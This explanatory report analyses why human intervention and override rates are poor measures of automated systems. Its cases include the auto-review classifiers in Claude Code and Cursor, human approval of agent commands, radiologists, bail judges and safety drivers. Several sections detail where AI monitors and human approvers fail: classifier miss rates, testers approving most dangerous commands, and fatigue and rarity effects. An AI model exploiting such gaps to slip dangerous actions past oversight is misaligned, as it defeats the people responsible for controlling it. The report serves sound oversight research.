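The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because its staff could handle no more. With more investigators, it could have followed more of the mandatory labels, and the override rate would have fallen even if workers had assessed each family the same way.

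### Decisions reversed on appeal

Online platforms use software to remove posts that break their rules, and users can appeal to have a person review the decision. The share of appeals that succeed can differ from the software's error rate because users choose which decisions to appeal. Someone who posted something harmless is usually more likely to appeal than someone who knowingly broke the rules.

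Suppose a platform's software removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them by mistake, an error rate of 5%. Reviewers reverse 90% of the mistaken removals that reach them and 1% of the correct ones. If 20% of the users with a mistaken removal appeal and 1% of the others do, there are 1,950 appeals and about 910 reversals, a reversal rate of 47%. Now suppose the platform hides the appeal form, so that only 2% of users with a mistaken removal appeal, while 5% of the others, many of them experienced spammers, appeal routinely. Reviewers then reverse about 138 of 4,850 decisions, so the reversal rate falls to 3% even though the software's error rate is still 5%.

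This is verification bias, as in the biopsy example. If the reviewers' reversals are correct, they give a minimum number of errors, but here that minimum is at most 0.9% of removals. Appeals against removals also don't cover harmful posts that the software left up. To estimate the error rate, the platform would have to review a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody appealed.

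### Blocked actions and refusal overrides

Claude Code in auto mode and the coding tool Cursor both use an automatic reviewer to block risky actions. These blocks are the closest thing to a large public record of refusals by AI systems, but the published figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, about 4% | Blocked actions | Actions that reached the reviewer |
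| Cursor, about 7% | Chats with at least one interruption | Chats that use the reviewer |
| Claude Code, 0.4% | Harmless actions blocked by mistake | Harmless actions in a test on staff usage |
| Claude Code at Gusto, about 10% | Sessions with at least one block | Sessions since mid-May 2026 |

Gomes and McPeak report the Cursor figures in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They also say that some business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked, but they don't say under what rules. The 0.4% figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the figure for the software company Gusto comes from a later Anthropic post.

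Cursor's 4% and Claude Code's 0.4% are hardly comparable. Claude Code's figure counts only mistakes, while Cursor's also includes correct blocks and covers only the small share of actions that its other safeguards don't settle.

Figures per action and per session are also hard to compare. If a reviewer blocks each action with probability b, the chance of at least one block in a session of n actions is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. With b = 0.4%, that chance is about 10% at 26 actions and 63% at 250. With b = 4%, it passes 10% after three actions. Gusto's 10% could come from long sessions with a reviewer that rarely blocks, or from very short sessions with one that blocks ten times as often. The formula assumes that blocks are independent. In practice, an agent may well try several versions of a blocked action in a row, which would lower the share of sessions affected. Anthropic presents the 10% as evidence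 that the reviewer does useful work without holding up legitimate tasks, but the figure alone doesn't support either claim.

The error rates of Claude Code's reviewer depend heavily on its threshold for blocking. The reviewer works in two stages that use the same information. The first is instructed to block when in doubt, and the second reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced needless blocks to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted.

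The 17% is uncertain because the test included only 52 dangerous actions from real use. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for an automatic reviewer to catch.

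These error rates allow a rough estimate of the refusal-override rate. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the full reviewer would block 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. If users released only the harmless actions, they would reverse 83% of the blocks. With only the first stage, they would reverse 99%. Both rates would look very bad, even though the users would have made no mistakes and the full reviewer would have blocked only about 0.4% of harmless actions.

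Neither company publishes the real figure, and no AI laboratory appears to publish how often people reverse its models' refusals. The rate is hard to measure partly because many refusals never lead to a decision by the user. In both products, the agent receives an explanation of the block and often finds a safer way to continue, so the user may not know about the block. An ordinary chat usually has no button to overrule a refusal, so people reword the request, give up or try another company's model. A laboratory would have to decide which of these count as overrides.

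### Whether few overrides mean rubber-stamping

Regulators often want a person to review important automated decisions, but worry that the person will simply approve everything. The UK Information Commissioner's Office warns in its guidance on AI and data protection that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. UK law gives people extra protection against such decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that the people overseeing high-risk systems can disregard, override or reverse the output, and are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It sets no minimum override rate, but an inspector could reasonably ask why a reviewer with that power never uses it.

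The obvious objection is that an accurate system gives reviewers little to override. The override rate V has the same formula as the intervention rate, using the quantities in the table below:

V = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here are two reviewers who each check 10,000 decisions.

| | Careful reviewer, good system | Careless reviewer, poor system |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate, e | 1% | 10% |
| Errors reversed, h | 90% | 10% |
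| Correct outputs reversed, f | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Overrides** | **about 140** | **145** |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 900 |

The override rates are nearly the same, but the careless reviewer misses 90 times as many errors. A low override rate is therefore a reason to investigate, as the British guidance implies by also including a check on whether reviewers can show their work. It doesn't prove that anyone is rubber-stamping.

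The override rate, V, is much stronger evidence if the regulator knows the system's error rate, e, from an independent check. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of overrides they make, so the share of errors they catch, h, is at most V/e. In the second column, V is 1.45% and e is 10%, so the reviewer caught at most 14.5% of the errors. An organisation can also measure h directly by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

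A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is real either. If the careless reviewer heard that the regulator was looking for signs of independent judgement, they could raise their override rate from 1.45% to 10% by reversing one decision in ten at random. Since the system is right 90% of the time, nine out of ten of those reversals would overturn a correct decision.

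## How much monitors differ from one another

A safety driver who takes over twice as often as a colleague may be more cautious or have a harder route. To measure how much monitors differ, researchers need to compare them on similar cases. The best evidence comes from hospitals and courts, where cases are assigned largely by chance.

### Radiologists with similar patients

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Their data cover 4,663,840 X-rays from US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments, read by 3,199 radiologists between 1999 and 2015. An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so patients who come to the same hospital at similar times get a radiologist more or less at random. To test this, the researchers compared 77 characteristics of the patients and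 their X-ray orders, which differed only slightly between radiologists who diagnose pneumonia often and those who diagnose it rarely.

A radiologist's diagnosis resembles a monitor's intervention, although these radiologists were not supervising an AI system. Both must decide whether to act on uncertain evidence, and acting can hide whether action was needed. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. If the radiologist does nothing and the patient is ill, the illness usually becomes obvious, so the study counts a miss when an undiagnosed patient receives a pneumonia diagnosis within the next ten days.

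After adjustment for differences between patients, a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates diagnoses pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, and one at the 90th percentile in 12.3%. Miss rates vary much more, from 0.2% of all patients at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients also missed more cases. The pattern was stronger in the 44 hospital units where the assignment of patients looked most random. If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, because each extra diagnosis would either catch a case or be unnecessary and leave the number of misses unchanged. So the radiologists must differ in skill, and those with high diagnosis rates must tend to be less skilled.

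The researchers measured how much skill matters by fitting a model similar to signal detection theory, in which each radiologist has a level of accuracy and a view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The average radiologist treats a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, with a range from 5.6 at the 10th percentile to 7.9 at the 90th. Giving everyone the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in misses by 78%. Giving everyone the same view of how bad a miss is would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on the variation in misses. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, including bell-shaped curves, but the finding that radiologists differ in skill does not.

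### Why assuming equal skill misleads

A less skilled radiologist may have a good reason to diagnose more patients. Chan and colleagues estimate that 5.1% of patients have pneumonia. The table shows the best threshold and the resulting rates for two radiologists who differ only in sensitivity, calculated from the formulas with that figure and the cost ratio of 6.7.

| Per 1,000 patients | More skilled (d′ = 3) | Less skilled (d′ = 2) |
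|---|---|---|
| Best threshold, c | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| Diagnoses | 76 | 97 |
| Unnecessary diagnoses | 31 | 62 |
| Missed cases of pneumonia | 6 | 16 |

Both radiologists weigh misses against false alarms in the same way, and each chooses the best threshold for their ability. The less skilled one finds it harder to tell who is ill, and so lowers the threshold to keep from missing even more cases. This radiologist still misses more than twice as many cases as the other, but someone who assumed equal skill would take the 97 diagnoses as a sign of extra caution and expect fewer misses.

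The same mistake can lead to bad policy. According to the study's estimates, making all radiologists use one threshold would do slightly more harm than good, because it would prevent some unnecessary diagnoses but cause more misses, which are more harmful. Improving the radiologists' skill would work much better. A company that told its most interventionist safety drivers to relax could make the same mistake if those drivers intervene often because they have trouble recognising danger.

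### Judges who override the same algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), comes closer to the supervision of AI because it compares people who could all override the same automated system, in this case bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For each defendant, an algorithm gave the judge two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for arrest on a new charge, and recommended release or detention. Cases again reached the judges more or less at random.

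A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people, or because they disagree about who is risky. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, they compared the results with those of releasing the 70% with the lowest risk scores. If the defendants the judge released missed court or were arrested more often than the algorithm's choices would have, the judge was worse than the algorithm at predicting risk.

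By this standard, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode it at similar rates and for defendants with similar records, so override rates would have given a court administrator almost no help in finding the judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm's decisions.

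The override rate is sometimes more informative. Angelova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hiring managers who more often overrode a recommendation system hired worse employees. A high rate went with poor judgement there, as it did among the radiologists. Frequent intervention can therefore indicate low skill or be uninformative about skill, depending on the setting.

The comparison of judges relies heavily on the random assignment of cases. With worst-case bounds alone, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

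### Thinner evidence from agents and cars

The evidence on people who supervise AI agents is much weaker. Guo and colleagues gave 20 people the same browser agent and the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, along with ten tasks of their own choice. Some participants never intervened. Some stepped in often and took turns with the agent, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some waited until late in the task and finished it themselves. The study shows that participants ranged from never intervening to intervening often, but the number of styles isn't a finding, because the researchers set their clustering method to find four groups.

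Different thresholds for danger or error explain only part of that range. Participants also stepped in because of preferences they had not mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, and some wanted to do more of the work themselves. The participants were ordinary users, so trained monitors with written instructions might differ less.

For self-driving cars, a field test by researchers at the Technical University of Munich shows that needless takeovers can noticeably change a rate. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, ran the open-source driving software Autoware in a Volkswagen van on a suburban route. In 26 rides and 236 km, there were 30 takeovers, or one every 7.9 km. An expert then examined the recorded data and sorted the takeovers into five categories:

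- critical safety failures, where an accident was highly probable
- precautions against a fault from which the car would probably have recovered
- takeovers needed only to prevent a traffic violation
- deadlocks, where the car had stopped safely but could not continue
- false positives, where the car was driving safely and legally

Six takeovers, or 20%, were false positives. In five, the van was approaching an object that it had already detected, and in the other it was approaching the stop line at a traffic light. Without these six, the rate would have been one takeover every 9.8 km. Seegert and colleagues attribute the false positives to a lack of trust in the software, but acknowledge that their categories are subjective and that another expert might have classified some events differently.

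The study does not compare safety drivers with one another. The counts for individual rides show no sign of large differences. Each ride had between zero and three takeovers, and six rides had none, compared with about eight expected by chance if every ride had the same underlying rate. But with so few takeovers per ride, even substantial differences between drivers could easily go unnoticed.

Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied safety drivers who supervised 25 human trainees in Las Vegas. The trainees drove cars by remote control while a safety driver sat in the car. Over 14,292 km, the safety drivers intervened 183 times, or once every 78 km. The rate fell sharply during a trainee's first 400 km, which Hans and Adamy took as evidence that the trainees were learning.

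Hans and Adamy counted only interventions they considered appropriate responses to a trainee's error, which should remove many false alarms. But the count still depends on how readily each safety driver intervenes. In 93% of the cases where a beginner braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light, the beginner had seen it and called it out but had not braked enough. In such a case, one safety driver might take over at once, while another might wait a second longer and see the car stop in time. The study compares trainees, not safety drivers, so a trainee with a patient safety driver could look more skilled than one with a nervous safety driver. They also say they cannot tell whether the errors would have led to danger.

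A study can avoid differences between monitors by using only one. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020), the same safety driver made every intervention in a self-driving mail vehicle on a university campus. The vehicle averaged 414 metres between interventions in summer and 283 metres in autumn, when returning students made the routes busier. Using one driver makes this comparison fairer, provided the driver's threshold for intervening stayed the same. But the overall average of 380 metres depends on one person's caution, so it is a poor basis for comparison with another laboratory's vehicle.

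### What a small team does to a comparison of firms

Companies employ many monitors, so some of the differences between individuals average out. To see how much, suppose that each monitor's intervention rate, on the same system and roads, is a typical rate multiplied by eᵇ, where b is normally distributed across monitors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.5, a monitor whose b is one standard deviation above the mean intervenes 1.65 times as often as a typical one, and a monitor at the 90th percentile intervenes 3.6 times as often as one at the 10th.

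Nobody has measured σ well for people who monitor AI. The range of diagnosis rates among radiologists implies a value of only about 0.13. The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the same 56 agent actions, which implies about 0.47, but three people are far too few for a reliable estimate. Signal detection theory suggests that σ could well be higher for safety drivers than for radiologists. A large share of the radiologists' diagnoses are real pneumonia, which most radiologists catch. Nearly all of the interventions by System A's monitor are false alarms, and the number of false alarms changes steeply with the monitor's threshold. If thresholds varied around System A's value of 2 with a standard deviation of only about 0.2, σ would be 0.5.

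Now suppose that a firm has n monitors who share the driving equally and make N interventions in total. Its rate is uncertain for two reasons. The number of interventions varies by chance, and if they are independent of one another, this gives the logarithm of the rate a variance of about 1/N. The firm also happens to employ these n people and not others, and the average of their n values of b has a variance of σ²/n. The two variances add up:

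variance of one firm's log rate ≈ σ²/n + 1/N

For the ratio of two such firms' rates, the variances of both firms add up:

variance of the log ratio ≈ 2(σ²/n + 1/N)

With σ = 0.5, 10 monitors and 200 interventions per firm, this is 2(0.025 + 0.005) = 0.06, so the standard deviation is 0.245. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.48, in each direction on the log scale. Since e^0.48 is about 1.6, the true ratio could plausibly be 1.6 times higher or lower than the measured one. An analyst who ignored the monitors would keep only the 1/N terms, get a variance of 0.01, and report a factor of about 1.2. (The formula is slightly optimistic, because a firm's total rate is an average of rates and not of their logarithms. Correcting for this raises 1.62 to 1.66.)

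Suppose one firm logs 200 interventions and another logs 280 over the same number of miles, a ratio of 1.4. The interval for this ratio is 0.87 to 2.25 when we account for differences between monitors, and 1.17 to 1.68 when we don't. The wider interval includes 1, so the two systems could be equally good, whereas the narrower one would suggest that the second firm's system needs more help.

Driving more miles with the same people barely helps.

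| Monitors per firm | Interventions per firm | Factor if monitors are ignored | Factor if they are included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1.22 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| 40 | 200 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 1.06 | 1.26 |

More miles reduce 1/N, but σ²/n stays at 0.025, which is already five sixths of the variance in the original example. Spreading the same 200 interventions over 40 monitors reduces the variance far more than driving ten times as far with 10 monitors. With a single monitor and a σ of 0.5, the campus vehicle's 380 metres between interventions could have been anything from about 140 metres to 1 km for a typical driver, even if the researchers had measured that one driver's rate perfectly.

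All of this depends on σ. If monitors differed only as much as the radiologists' diagnosis rates do, the factor for 10 monitors and 200 interventions would be 1.25, and ignoring the differences between monitors would do little harm. A company can estimate σ from its own records if it assigns monitors to vehicles and routes at random. If 10 monitors averaged 20 interventions each, the standard deviation of their counts would be about 4.5 from chance alone, but about 12 if σ were 0.5.

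### Differences that do not average out

The calculation assumes that both firms draw their monitors from the same pool and train them the same way. If one firm tells all its drivers to take over at the first doubt, every driver's takeover rate rises, and hiring more drivers doesn't cancel the effect. With 1,000 drivers each and unlimited miles, Fleets A and B could estimate the ratio of their takeover rates to within about 5%, even if σ were 0.5. But the estimate would still be close to 20, even though their software is identical.

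Such firm-wide differences can easily be larger than the factor of 1.6 that comes from which ten people a company happens to employ. A modest drop in the threshold can triple the intervention rate, as in the calculation for Nuro, and one training course could cause such a drop in all of a company's monitors. Recruitment can have a similar effect. In the bail study, the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, so a court that hired mainly former police officers and prosecutors might have had a smaller share of skilled judges, however many it hired.

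A company cannot see these differences in its own records, because all its monitors follow the same instructions and use the same software. The radiologist study doesn't measure them either. Because patients differ between hospital units, it compares radiologists within each unit, which leaves out any habits the whole unit shares. Monitors from different firms would have to judge the same cases, such as a shared set of recordings, to separate a firm's caution from the quality of its system.

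## How a monitor's caution changes with experience and fatigue

The same monitor may also act differently over time. Monitors learn how a system behaves, tire during a shift and relax after months without trouble. Any of these changes can lower the intervention rate even if the system has not changed.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code shows how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval, where the agent never stops to ask permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

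As users gain experience, they auto-approve more actions, which seems to show less supervision, but they also interrupt more often, which seems to show more. Both trends can be true because users approve an action before it runs and interrupt while the agent is working. Suppose a new user works through 100 turns and the agent asks permission four times in each. The user rejects 3% of the 400 requests and interrupts 5 turns, for 17 interventions in total. After switching to full auto-approval, the same user receives no requests and interrupts 9 of 100 turns. The interruption rate has almost doubled, but the total number of interventions has almost halved. Some of the new interruptions may replace rejections, since a user who no longer sees a bad command in advance has to stop it midway.

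Anthropic acknowledges explanations other than active monitoring, namely that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action. The study covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

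### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's staff

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so a better agent probably explains part of the drop.

It is hard to say how much the higher success rate contributed to the drop in interventions. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and how difficult it was. Doubling the success rate can also remove very different shares of failures. Going from 10% to 20% removes only a ninth of them, while going from 40% to 80% removes two thirds. The staff had also gained four months of experience, and may have written clearer instructions or chosen auto-approval more often. A change in the monitor alone could produce a drop of this size. In the earlier worked example, interventions fell by 37% only because the monitor wrongly believed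 that failures had halved.

The longest turns give some evidence that users' behavior changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, but if better models were the only cause, the length should have jumped at each release. Growing trust would explain the smooth growth, but so would more ambitious tasks or gradual improvements to the product. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled, so the decline may reflect newcomers' habits.

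Harder work can also reduce human involvement. When other companies' software used Claude, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. If a company's agents moved on to harder work, human involvement could therefore fall even if the agents needed more help.

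### Testing human approval

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence, because every tester faced a command known to be dangerous. A research vendor recruited the testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. The prompt was dangerous only in its text, so approving it did no harm.

Testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier (its automatic check) blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate did not change with session length. People would also have been a poor backup for the classifier, since testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

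Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that would explain some of the drop.

The study gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, which matters because someone who rejected every prompt would have caught every dangerous command. But the missing figure is unlikely to change the comparison with the classifier. In an earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which together with its 89% hit rate implies a d′ of about 3.9. Testers, with a hit rate of 13.6%, would have matched that only if they had rejected fewer than one safe command in a million. In daily use, people reject 3% of prompts, most of which are probably safe.

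A developer whose live database is at risk might well catch more than these testers did. Even Anthropic, which has an interest in promoting auto mode, wrote in an earlier post that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that approval fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that auto mode resists attacks.

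Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of the rejected plans are probably harmless ones that the user doesn't like, but users are evidently reading the plans, since they reject so many.

Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Rejections per session can therefore fall because users see fewer requests, even if they are as cautious as before about the requests that remain.

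### Why people catch fewer dangers

Testers could have gone from catching 17% of dangerous commands to catching 5% because they raised their threshold, lost sensitivity or stopped reading some of the prompts.

False alarms help tell these apart. If testers initially rejected 3% of safe commands, the same as the overall rejection rate in daily use, the standard model gives the following results.

| | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected |
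|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% |
| Later, with a higher threshold | 5% | 0.5% |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 5% | 3% |
| Later, with 71% of prompts approved unread | 5% | 0.9% |

If almost all prompts are safe, the last column nearly equals the rejection rate a company would see in its log. With a higher threshold, that rate falls by five sixths, and a manager might conclude that the agent had improved. With lower sensitivity, the rate stays the same, but users go from catching one dangerous command in six to one in twenty. A steady intervention rate therefore doesn't prove that monitors are still alert.

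When testers leave prompts unread, an analyst can easily mistake this for a change in their judgment. Putting 5% and 0.9% into the usual formulas would give a higher threshold and a d′ that had fallen from 0.93 to 0.73, even though testers judged the prompts they read exactly as before. Klein and Feltmate (2025) warn about this problem in *The vigilance decrement*, their review of 75 years of research on sustained attention.

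False alarms are also little use when they are already rare. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a higher threshold cannot noticeably lower a false-alarm rate that starts near zero. The analyst sees only that hits have fallen, and may blame a drop in sensitivity. A company whose safety drivers almost never take over needlessly would have this problem.

### Long hours on watch

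Psychologists call the decline in detections during a long watch the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of it in 1948. His participants watched a clock hand for occasional double steps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

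Researchers have argued since 1963 about what causes the decline. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that people's thresholds rose during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people's sensitivity fell. By the late 1970s, most experiments supported the explanation that thresholds rose. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues then found lower sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions.

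Some of the apparent loss of sensitivity may come from having too few false alarms to measure. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Thomson and colleagues in which people watched a stream of words for four-legged animals. Most of the other words were everyday objects, which are hard to mistake for animals, so the researchers added some animals without four legs to produce more false alarms. When they analyzed only the responses to animal words, sensitivity no longer fell, but the threshold still rose. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never declines. The evidence for a rising threshold is stronger, and *Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks* found that hits and false alarms fell together, which is the typical sign of a rising threshold.

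Most takeovers by a cautious driver are false alarms, so the takeover rate falls if the driver's threshold for taking over rises through the day. A company that lengthened its drivers' shifts could therefore report fewer takeovers per mile while its cars became more dangerous to the public.

Regular feedback, which safety drivers rarely get, can slow the decline in sensitivity. In an 18-minute task in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by about 1.1 standard deviations without feedback and 0.4 with it. The threshold also rose less with feedback.

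Approving permission prompts is more like pressing a key for every digit except 3 than like watching a clock, because the user has to respond to every prompt and the response is almost always the same. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that mistakes in such key-pressing tests also depend on how well people can hold back a habitual response. Some testers may have noticed the dangerous command just too late to stop themselves clicking "approve".

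### When danger is rare

Even a well-rested monitor tends to miss rare dangers, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. According to Caruso and colleagues, making targets rare can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%. A leading explanation is that people both raise their threshold for reporting a target and give up searching sooner. Similarly, a programmer who expects every command to be harmless might read only the first few words of each.

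Expertise does not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. They missed 12% of the same cancers when the cases appeared in a set where cancer was common.

The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, so lower sensitivity may explain some of the gap.

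If monitors catch a smaller share of failures as a system improves, more failures may get past them than before. Suppose that false alarms are negligible, failures fall from 100 to 50, and the share that monitors catch falls from 90% to 60%. Interventions then fall from 90 to 30, but undetected failures rise from 10 to 20.

Making danger seem more common can reverse the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one improved detection of rare targets. The successful remedy inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, so people had probably become more willing to say "yes". If a company frequently planted dangerous commands to keep its monitors alert, its intervention rate could rise for the same reason.

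### Drivers who trust the car

*Complacency* means checking a system less because it has worked well so far. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* links it to the change from operating a machine to supervising one that very rarely fails. Unlike fatigue, complacency can build up over weeks and persist after a good night's sleep.

Partly automated cars steer and control their speed but rely on the driver to keep watching, so they provide evidence of how a monitor's caution changes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, ran two month-long studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it switched on. If the car detected no hands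 on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then gave stronger warnings if the driver did not respond.

Between the first and fourth weeks, the number of Autopilot reminders that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64% per 1,000 miles. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, so the fall is not evidence that they had become more attentive. Around the time of the reminders, they looked away from the road more, took both hands off the wheel more and did more unrelated things. The size of the fall is uncertain because only 72 reminders escalated during the whole month. One driver caused 12 of the 16 that continued until the car locked the driver out of Autopilot.

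In the other study, 29 people drove a Volvo with a similar system. Two of the three groups were more often distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, so inattention does not always take weeks to develop. The groups used different software versions, and the third consisted of frequent highway drivers, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

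Newer cars use cameras to check where the driver is looking. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested such a system in a simulator. It warned drivers who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for 10 seconds in any 30. In the first study, 22 people took five drives over about two weeks, and the car handled everything correctly until near the end of the last one. The share of time they spent looking away stayed at around 20%, but single glances away tended to get longer over the first four drives. (The researchers did not test this change statistically.)

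Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed to react to a construction barrier and gave no warning. Nineteen of the 22 drivers either intervened only after passing a speed-limit sign that the car had also missed or didn't intervene at all, and two hit the barrier. The study shows that a driver can satisfy an attention monitor and still react too late, but it can't show that experience made people slower, because nobody faced this failure on the first drive.

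In a second study, the car signaled five times per drive that it could not handle a situation and that the driver should take over. These 23 drivers trusted the car less and looked at its status display more. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that these takeover requests help people keep monitoring and intervene better. A car that regularly issues them may therefore have a more alert driver than one that almost never does, although its takeover rate looks much worse.

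### More caution after an accident

Caution can also increase. Safety drivers may take over sooner after a publicised accident at another company, such as the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car. The closest research is on failures that people experience themselves. In both of Nkusi and colleagues' studies, average trust fell after the barrier incident. *How Can I Trust You?* hypothesises that drivers monitor more closely as soon as the automation fails, then slowly relax once it works reliably again. News of another company's crash might have a weaker effect, or a stronger one if managers responded with new instructions.

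The earlier monitor, with a d′ of 3, intervenes 677 times per 10,000 situations when 10 of them are dangerous. If news of an accident makes this monitor believe that failures are twice as common as they are, the monitor's threshold in the model drops from 1.50 to 1.27. Interventions rise by about half, to roughly 1,030, and misses fall from 0.67 to 0.42. The supervised system becomes safer, but its intervention rate gets worse.

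If several companies' rates rose in the same week, news of the accident would be a more likely cause than a fault in one company's software. The return to normal would be harder to recognise, because the monitors' fear might take months to fade. A company that began its chart just after the accident could show its rate falling by about a third without having changed its software.

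## How targets and pay change what monitors do

Fatigue and growing trust change a monitor's caution without anyone intending it. Managers can also affect it by telling monitors when to act or by letting them know that investors care about the intervention rate.

Suppose investors judge a self-driving car company by its takeover rate, and the company wants to halve it. Persuading drivers to wait a little longer before taking over might be much faster than improving the software, which might take years. In the earlier model, drivers with a d′ of 3 and a threshold of 1.50 take over 677 times per 10,000 situations, 10 of which are dangerous. If engineers made all 10 safe, takeovers would fall only to 668, because nearly all takeovers are false alarms. (Real improvements may also make the car look less alarming in safe situations, which would reduce takeovers further.) Raising the threshold to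 1.84 would halve takeovers to 338.

The higher threshold would also raise misses from 0.67 to 1.23 per 10,000 situations. The drivers would fail to prevent almost twice as many accidents, but that is only one more in about 18,000 situations, so a small fleet might drive for months before the first additional crash. The company would avoid about 600 takeovers for each extra miss. The takeover rate doesn't count misses, so it would show only an improvement.

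This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government tries to use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law. Their causal form fits best here, because the company changes the measure without affecting what it is supposed to track. The adversarial form also applies if the company does this to impress investors or a regulator.

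Even if no company changes its behaviour, an investor who picks the company with the lowest takeover rate will tend to pick one with unusually relaxed drivers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

### Critics inside and outside the industry

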